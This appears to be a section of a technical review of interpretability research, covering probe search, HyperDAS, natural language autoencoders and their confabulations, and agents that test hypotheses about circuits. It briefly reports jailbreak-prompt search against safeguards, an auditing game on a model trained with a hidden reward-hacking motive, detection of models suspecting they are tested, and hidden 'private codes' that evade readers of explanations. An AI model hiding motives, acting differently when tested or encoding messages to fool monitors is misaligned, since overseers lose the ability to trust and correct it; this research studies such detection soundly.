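The two closest published systems each cover part of this design, and neither uses reinforcement learning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which rewards accuracy. It searches for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe architectures, scored by their weighted error on validation data. Accuracy is a sensible reward here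 because the probe only has to detect the requests, whether or not Gemini itself uses the information the probe reads.

The search reduced the weighted test error from 3.53% to 2.53%, which the researchers estimate is about half of the possible improvement. Much of the gain came from very long prompts, where the original probe missed 88% of attacks and the new one missed 5%. The best hand-designed probes did equally well. Kramár and colleagues think a large early gain in the validation score came from "climbing randomness", because some random starting points happened to suit the validation data. They reduced the problem by testing each architecture from several starting points.

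They also used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program wrongly counted the missing responses as successes.

The second system, *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is a network that takes a concept in words, such as "the country of a city", and chooses which tokens and directions to patch. For the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it picks the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris". Copying the activations along the chosen directions from "Paris" to "Vienna" makes the model answer "France". Training rewards causal effect, favoring patches that change the chosen attribute but not others, such as the city's language. One trained network can cover all 23 attributes in the RAVEL benchmark, though the researcher still picks the layer.

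Sun and colleagues trained a separate HyperDAS network for each type of entity in RAVEL and averaged 84.7, compared with 76.0 for an extended version of DAS that always patches the same token. They found two ways the network could score well without locating the concept. It could detect whether the prompt asked about the attribute it was supposed to change, and do nothing if it did not. They blocked this by hiding that part of the prompt from the network. It could also blend activations from many tokens, which worked in training but failed when each token had to match exactly one other.

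A third oddity was that, for cities with three-token names, the network nearly always read the attribute from the last token but wrote it to the second-last. A concept stored in one place should be both readable and changeable there. When Sun and colleagues made the network treat both prompts alike, the average score fell to 76.9. Nearly all of the drop came from verbs and occupations, and the scores for cities and physical objects rose slightly.

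## Reinforcement learning that trains a model to describe activations

Policies like MechRL and networks like HyperDAS choose among edges, tokens or directions. Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to write hypotheses about activations in plain English, but it is hard to decide which descriptions to reward because nobody knows the correct one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead reward a description if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

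The natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation, at one layer and one token, whereas the neuron labels covered earlier summarise what one component responds to across many texts. Older systems called activation oracles also put activations into words, by answering questions such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train oracles partly on questions whose answers they already know, which limits the training data, but they can train an NLA without such answers.

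### How the training works

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target, which is the model under study.

The **verbaliser** receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the program inserts the activation h in place of that token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes an explanation z, a few short passages of text. The **reconstructor** keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and outputs an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training minimises the average squared error,

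L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

with every activation first scaled to length 1. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training has two stages:

1. **Supervised start.** An unmodified copy of the target has never met a middle-layer activation where a word should be, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce the guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
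2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and each earns a higher reward the smaller its reconstruction error. Suppose four explanations have errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The first two beat the group's average, so training makes text like them more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns by ordinary regression from the same explanations.

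The loss does not require readable English. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs drifted into garbled text while FVE went up. A penalty on the KL divergence between the verbaliser's current and initial word probabilities also keeps its writing close to its original style.

With both safeguards, FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens of text per activation, so running one on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

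Chalnev (2026) had independently developed nearly the same method two months earlier in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev was less enthusiastic about the results, and found that the descriptions were often plausible but "very lossy" and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

### Evidence that the explanations carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether explanations contain things that the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. On five such tests, NLAs for three Claude models improved during reinforcement learning. Some of the gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions, so it had already reached most of its final accuracy after the initial supervised training. The researchers point out that a language model that simply read the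 original text would probably do well on all five tests.

The researchers also used explanations to steer the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last token of that line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at that token. About half the time, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

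Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public API.

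The most convincing case involves a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely any other. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. The training data are independent of the NLA, so this is real confirmation. In another case, the researchers used attribution graphs to corroborate an NLA's explanation of why the model had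 ignored a tool's output.

NLAs have also helped in an auditing game whose target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an auditing agent with an NLA uncovered the motive 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so its descriptions may reflect knowledge in its own weights as well as the activation.

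Anthropic's use of NLAs to detect whether a model suspects a test is harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The explanations suggested this suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from representations of being in a test, the rate rose or fell as expected. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. They argue that the experiments show some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

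### False claims in the explanations

NLA explanations contain many confabulations, which are specific claims that the evidence contradicts or does not support. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic advises reading explanations for repeated themes.

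The results for open models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split explanations into separate claims and had a language model check each against the source text. For the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims. For a text that gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

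Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The correlation between FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B. These correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. The index averages the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, and the defects seem to account for most of the increase. They roughly doubled, while the share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points.

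The judge compared claims with the source text rather than with the model's computation. It could therefore mark a claim as unsupported because the text didn't state it, even if the claim correctly described the model's prediction of the next word or its representation of the text as a possible trick. So the 76 to 93% is not the share of claims that are false about the model. A claim that the text supports may also be unrelated to what the model was computing.

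Zhang and Turner also saw a decline on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude judged 21% of their NLA's claims plausible after the supervised start and 7.6% at the end of training. The flat rate Anthropic reported may be specific to its larger models or to its way of judging claims.

Yet the explanations became more useful over the same period. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the explanation and asked it questions about the source text. With the released NLAs, the model picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. They also paired texts that differ in one important respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more probability the model gave to the right answer when it read the explanation of the right text instead of the other text's explanation. This difference roughly doubled within the first few hundred training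 steps.

### Why reconstruction does not require the truth

A false explanation can still be informative because the reconstructor learns which claims go with which activations. If the verbaliser names the same king whenever a text concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor learns to associate that name with the dynasty. The name then improves reconstruction even for texts that never mention the king.

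Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying a state and characterising it. They imagine a two-part explanation, in which a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents a decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shift the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the two accounts because they predict different effects on the model's output.

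One of Anthropic's own experiments seems to be evidence against this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld answer that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment never tested claims about what the model was doing. They also point out that deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. This would be expected if the reward depends on how close claims are to the activation and true claims are usually the closest.

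Zhang and Turner tested the issue more directly. They told Claude to write false statements about each text, then trained an NLA on these in the supervised stage. FVE after this stage was 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal NLA. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.68, almost the same as the normal NLA's 0.70, but 99.3% of the claims were still implausible. FVE was high partly because the false statements usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA that learned to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67.

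The reward removes text that carries no information. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every training description, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, because a sentence that never changes cannot help distinguish one activation from another. False sentences can still help if they vary with the input.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on specific claims by changing them one at a time. In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changing a claim made a detectable difference only about 2% of the time. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the information was known to be present. In small models trained on synthetic stories and marketplace reports, Dingeto found the opposite problem in all five standard runs. These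 models developed "private codes", in which the reconstructor relied on false wording, including claims about facts that the target had not yet read. A second reconstructor, trained without this pair's explanations, mostly ignored the codes.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out hidden codes. If a verbaliser swapped the words "Russian" and "Spanish" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every score would stay the same, but a person reading the explanation would learn the wrong language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, which reduced FVE only slightly. Those checks can detect a code in the exact wording or word order, but a consistent swap of meanings would survive translation.

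True statements can also go unrewarded, as an example from Lek and colleagues shows. Let the activation be one of four equally likely directions of length 1: right, left, up or down. Without an explanation, the reconstructor might as well guess "right". The squared error is then 0 if the answer is right, 4 if it is left, and 2 if it is up or down, which averages 2. A true explanation, "horizontal", leaves only right and left, with errors of 0 and 4. The average is still 2, so the explanation receives no reward for ruling out half of the possibilities.

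In general, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Any true statement that leaves this average unchanged gets no credit. (The example says nothing about false statements, and an explanation that said "right" would earn the full reward.)

Extra training can therefore improve an NLA's reconstruction while making its explanations less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several tests over 500 rounds of training. Results on all of them improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem and less useful for dating old books.

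### Proposed repairs

**Flow-NLA**, from Lek and colleagues, changes the reconstruction task. The reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1 and ε is random noise,

and has to remove the noise. In the four-direction example, a noisy copy might lie midway between right and up. The word "horizontal" now settles the matter, so it earns a reward. Training covers many noise levels, from almost pure signal to almost pure noise.

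The table compares ordinary NLAs with Flow-NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same models. Accuracy is the share of questions about the source text that a reader answered correctly from the explanation alone.

| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NLA | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
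| Gemma-3-12B | NLA | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | NLA | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA keeps the information and makes fewer unsupported claims, but most of its claims are still unsupported. It mainly prevents the increase in unsupported claims that ordinary training causes. It is unclear why it helps, since the new reward does not check claims against the text either. Lek and colleagues also note that other differences between the runs limit what they can attribute to the reward.

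**A judge of factual accuracy** is the most direct remedy. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and rewarded accurate claims. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they had used a judge throughout training, the verbaliser instead learned to write vague phrases like "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". The judge neither rewards nor penalises claims it cannot check, including claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most needs to trust.

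Dingeto's approach, RECAP, **trains the target**. While the target learns to predict text, small linear classifiers attached to one of its layers learn to predict chosen facts from the activations, and the target's weights adjust to make this easier. In the synthetic models, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, 44 to 46% of the words that the verbaliser reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate probe was more reliable than the verbaliser's prose, scoring a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

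RECAP covers only the facts someone chose in advance, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. It also makes information readable without making the model use it. When Dingeto patched the layer, the model's behaviour barely changed.

**Rewards based on interventions** come closest to what Šekrst and Geld ask for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward models. Its explainer reads two answers and proposes a feature, such as a stylistic habit, to explain why the reward model scored one higher. Another language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

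In nine combinations of explainer and reward model, this raised the share of explanations that passed in both directions by 5 to 16 percentage points. In the best case, the share rose from 32% to 48%, so more than half still failed. A rewrite can also change more than the intended feature, so an explanation may pass for the wrong reason.

RewardExplainer works only on text, not on activations. The couplet experiment suggests how an NLA could use the same kind of reward, by editing a claim, reconstructing the activation, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The signal would be noisy, because the steering worked only about half the time even in that hand-picked case. Many claims in NLA explanations also predict nothing definite about behaviour.

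### Whether the explanations add anything to the prompt

The target computes its activations from the prompt, so an explanation may just repeat what a reader could already see in the prompt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this "text inversion" and finds that many of the oracles' apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. Denamganaï proves more generally that when the transcript determines the answer to a question, neither the activation nor an explanation of it can carry more information about that answer than the transcript does.

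In practice, the explanations carry far less information. Denamganaï took 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, wrote a true account of each, and made false versions by changing one or two claims. Judges then ranked the accounts. A score of 0% means that the evidence helped no more than evidence from a different conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. For Qwen, judges who read the explanation scored 58 to 74% at identifying which conversation an account described. A language model judge scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at telling the true account from the altered ones, but 92 to 100% when it read the transcript. Private codes did not explain the gap.

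A fairer test uses something that can't be determined from the transcript. Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions and reran each question without its hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little information about whether it had caused the answer.

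*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested natural behaviour on a larger scale. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE's agent renamed the parameters a and b. The claim that renaming the parameters would change the behaviour therefore has a known answer. Claims counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

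Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which claims were true. In one condition it read only the transcript. In the others it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), up to five times per claim. None of the three tools improved its predictions on either of two target models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools, and prompts that another model had optimised overnight didn't help either. The tools did change some predictions, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

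Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not intervene on them, because an intervention could have come close to revealing the answer. The test therefore doesn't cover how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated the language-switching bug, when they took a possible cause from an explanation and then looked for it in the training data.

Bazzani and Mossing found one task where Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. The task was to guess a blogger's age group, the period of an old book or an essay writer's native language, and the result held for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The model's activations apparently contain information about the author that it fails to report when asked. Some of the advantage may come from the verbaliser, which was trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet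 4.6, a stronger model.

Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read the documents alone, so NLA explanations have less to add when a stronger model can read the text. But a developer auditing its most capable model may have no stronger model to use. The auditing game differs because the hidden motive came from training and did not have to be visible in any one conversation. Karvonen and colleagues caution that such motives come from narrow fine-tuning, and that nobody yet knows whether tools that find them also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

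## Agents that design and run their own experiments

The predictors in Karvonen and colleagues' study could read a model's activations but not change them. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do both, so it can test an explanation before reporting it.

### One component, step by step

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which they published in June 2026. It starts from a circuit that someone has already located, and works out what each component does. One of their models computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the same program that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr. The agent gets five examples of inputs and outputs and the names of the circuit's two components, an MLP layer and an attention head, but no description of the task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, its work on the MLP layer went like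 this:

1. **Observe.** The agent wrote code to compare the layer's outputs on "x", "a", "b" and "c". At this stage it may look at activations but not intervene on them. The output for "x" was at a distance of about 2.65 from the others, which were all within 0.07 of each other.
2. **Propose.** It hypothesised that the layer signals whether the current token is "x".
3. **Write a test.** The test has to be an intervention, and the agent has to state the expected result in advance. It planned to replace the layer's output on an "x" with its output on a "c", and the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the model's answer should change as if the token itself had changed. No effect, or an effect in the wrong direction, would refute it.
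4. **Run it.** The two patches produced 97% and 99% of the predicted change.
5. **Decide.** The agent accepted the hypothesis. Its instructions tell it to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. After a refutation it records which claim failed and tries again, with up to three hypotheses per component.

The layer probably doesn't encode *which* token is present, because its observed outputs for "a", "b" and "c" were almost identical. The patches alone would not have ruled this out.

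The attention head was harder to describe correctly. One description was right that the head computes the running fraction, but wrong that it attends mainly to the "x" tokens. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages the MLP layer's signal. If it read only from the "x" tokens, the average would be 1 as soon as the first "x" appeared. One test replaced the head's output with an average value and measured how the model's answers changed. The answers would get worse under either account, so the test could not show which was correct.

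### Results on 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues' benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, consists of 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. The program behind each circuit shows what every component should do. The agent assigns each component one of five roles, such as "aggregator" for a component that summarises several positions, and writes a short description of it. It also describes the whole task. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

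| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Guessing each component's role from its type alone would give an accuracy of 64%. In this benchmark, every attention head is an aggregator or a "router", and every MLP layer has one of the other three roles. Labelling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a "mapper", the most common role for each, would get 104 of the 163 components right. The component descriptions are harder to guess, and no model scored much above 0.6 on them.

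An agent can also work out the task from the five examples without looking inside the model. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, which used the same language model as HYVE but could choose its own method. It identified the task as often as HYVE (77% of the time), but it ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. HYVE's roles and component descriptions were better.

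### Where the runs failed

Khan and colleagues conclude that the agents have more trouble validating hypotheses than proposing them. The researchers rated the hypotheses and planned tests by hand for 17 components. With each of the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. The planned tests were weaker, averaging 1.71 out of 2 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. In one case, an agent claimed that an MLP layer detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but its test did not examine those tokens.

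GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. The errors were mostly simple mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and positions that were off by one because of the start-of-text token. If no hypothesis passes, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

This is good evidence that validation is weak, but it doesn't show that the proposals are good. A hypothesis can fit the observations and still be false. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage and kept each first hypothesis, the description scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, so the full loop rarely turned a bad explanation into a good one. Weak tests could explain this result, but so could an agent that correctly rejects a wrong hypothesis and then fails to propose the right one.

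### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit, found by other researchers, that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". They picked ten components and used ablations and patches to work out each one's role themselves. The paper that first described the circuit appeared after the training cutoffs of the three commercial models, so the agents were unlikely to know the answers.

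Four of the ten components look important but are not. For example, when Khan and colleagues read the last MLP layer's output with the logit lens, the correct sum was among the top five predictions 57% of the time, but removing the layer lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

The agent running on Claude revised its hypothesis about one attention head after an experiment contradicted it. The head attends mostly to C, so the agent first proposed that it was one of the main heads carrying C to the end of the prompt. The agent predicted that ablating the head would reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not change. It then proposed that the head was a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing. When it ablated all three, accuracy fell well below the level with only the other two ablated. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own measurements, where removing the other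 two heads lowered accuracy to 41% and removing this one as well lowered it to 12%.

Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini had the best component descriptions on the benchmark, but here it got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a logit-lens reading as proof that a component mattered. HYVE's standard prompt may have encouraged this, since it presents every listed component as one that researchers have already identified as causally relevant. Ten components are too few to rank the three models, but Gemini's reversal is a reason not to rely on rankings obtained on tiny models.

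### Comparing an agent with published analyses

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues ran their agent on six circuits that people had already analysed. These included indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that keeps track of which object is in which box. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's component descriptions to one in the original paper, and a description counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the right one.

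As a baseline, the same language model received a fixed set of attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching results for each component and described the component in one go. The agent did about as well as this baseline, and both often matched the published answer. Haklay and colleagues found three reasons to distrust this comparison, which would otherwise suggest that the freedom to design experiments added nothing.

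Some of the published answers are open to dispute. One paper calls a head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", but the agent could not find that pattern consistently. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. In the LLaMA-7B circuit, the original researchers labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts, only 12 gave that object the most attention more than half the time. An agent that accurately described one of the other 28 could lose marks.

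The score also does not reflect how the agent reached its answer. While studying one of the Name Mover heads, the agent wrote new prompts to test when the head works, including one in which a company sends a proposal to a client. It concluded that the head handles human names but not companies. The one-shot baseline could not have checked this, but the agent gets no credit for it, and its score would not drop if the claim were false, as long as GPT-5 still matched the description to a Name Mover. The matching is easiest for greater-than, which has only two published descriptions, one for all the heads and one for all the MLP layers.

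The most serious problem is that the language model may have learned the answer in training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, and it listed all three Name Movers and all four S-Inhibition heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This was not evident from the agent's normal output, which never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the original paper's terms, and still contained mistakes. For the box-tracking task, Claude guessed a broadly similar mechanism from a single example prompt, though it did not recall the paper. Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their benchmark because models may have memorised the circuit.

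To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence. They mixed each IOI result with a randomly shuffled copy,

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

and increased α from 0 to 1. Above about 0.7, accuracy fell sharply for both the agent and the baseline, so neither was simply reciting the paper. At lower levels it barely changed, which could mean that memory filled the gaps or that the real pattern was still visible.

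The second possibility is quite plausible. Suppose a head gives 87% of its attention to the correct name. With α at 0.6, the correct name still shows 35%, and shuffling moves the other 52% to a random token. That token changes with each prompt while the correct name keeps appearing, so an agent that sees ten prompts could notice the pattern. A more direct test would be to swap the labels of two heads. An agent that follows the evidence would describe the head that produced the results, while one that relies on memory would describe the head named on the label.

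### Swapping heads that supposedly share a function

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends (the KQ weights) separately from those that determine what it writes (the OV weights). The distance between two heads is

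d = ½ (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap)),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities.

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. The table gives the average over all heads, and its last two columns are also averaged over repeated runs.

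| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

(Random groups score below zero because the formula compares each head's own group with whichever other group happens to be closest.)

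The published groups scored highest or tied for highest on every circuit, so the score reflects something that human researchers also saw. The agent beat random grouping on all of them but was again no better than the baseline overall. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones. On the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, the two were almost unrelated. The score could therefore help researchers choose among runs of the same agent, which vary a lot in their results.

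However, it tests only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could describe every group wrongly and still get a perfect score. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable even if they do different things, because swapping their weights changes little.

### Mechanist and its verification agent

HYVE and the agent from Haklay and colleagues explain components that somebody else has chosen. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that starts from a research topic and finds its own questions. The system draws on a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and a library of 32 methods. One agent proposes hypotheses, another designs and runs the experiments, and a third verifies the results.

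The verification agent checks that the data and metrics are reliable and that every reported number comes from a completed experiment. If the results support the hypothesis, it then tests whether they hold with other methods, datasets or models. When something fails, a fourth agent decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment, using a separate review by GPT-5.4. The cycle repeats until the finding passes or the budget runs out.

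These checks are only partly independent. Each agent has its own context and sees the others' work only through files, so the verifier doesn't see all of the proposer's reasoning. But in the case studies all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and may miss the same errors, which makes the review by GPT-5.4 valuable. A pass is also weaker evidence when the same kind of check is repeated after each revision.

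One of the case studies concerns beliefs. A prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then asks either where it really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. Mechanist looked for attention heads responsible for each kind of answer. To count as found, a set of heads had to meet several conditions:

- Ablating the heads lowers accuracy on their own question by at least 30 percentage points.
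- The drop is clearly larger than for 20 random sets of heads.
- Accuracy on the other question and on plain factual questions falls by no more than 10 points.
- The model's general ability to predict text hardly changes.

In Pythia-1B, setting one attention head to zero lowered accuracy on questions about what James thinks from 86% to 34%, with little effect on anything else. The search found no clean result in the smaller Pythia-410M, so its conditions were strict enough that it could fail.

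The heads for the question of where the final really is may simply make the model less likely to repeat a place mentioned in the prompt, whether or not anyone holds a belief about it. Setting three of them to zero lowered accuracy on that question from 78% to 21% but raised accuracy on what James thinks to 100%. Both changes mean that the model answered "Los Angeles" more often. The conditions would not rule out this simpler explanation, since they allow accuracy on the question about James to rise. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help test it.

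Mechanist also used the heads to improve the models' answers. A probe identified the type of question, and the system amplified the matching heads. On new facts, this raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B, far more than a hint in the prompt did. But the search had failed to find clean belief heads in Pythia-410M, where the gain was largest, so a useful intervention is not good evidence that the explanation behind it is right.

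Wang and colleagues also had Mechanist test the main claims of 16 recent papers without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts scored its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis at 83 to 92%, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. These scores measure how well Mechanist tests a claim it is given, not how often its own discoveries are true. The researchers recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

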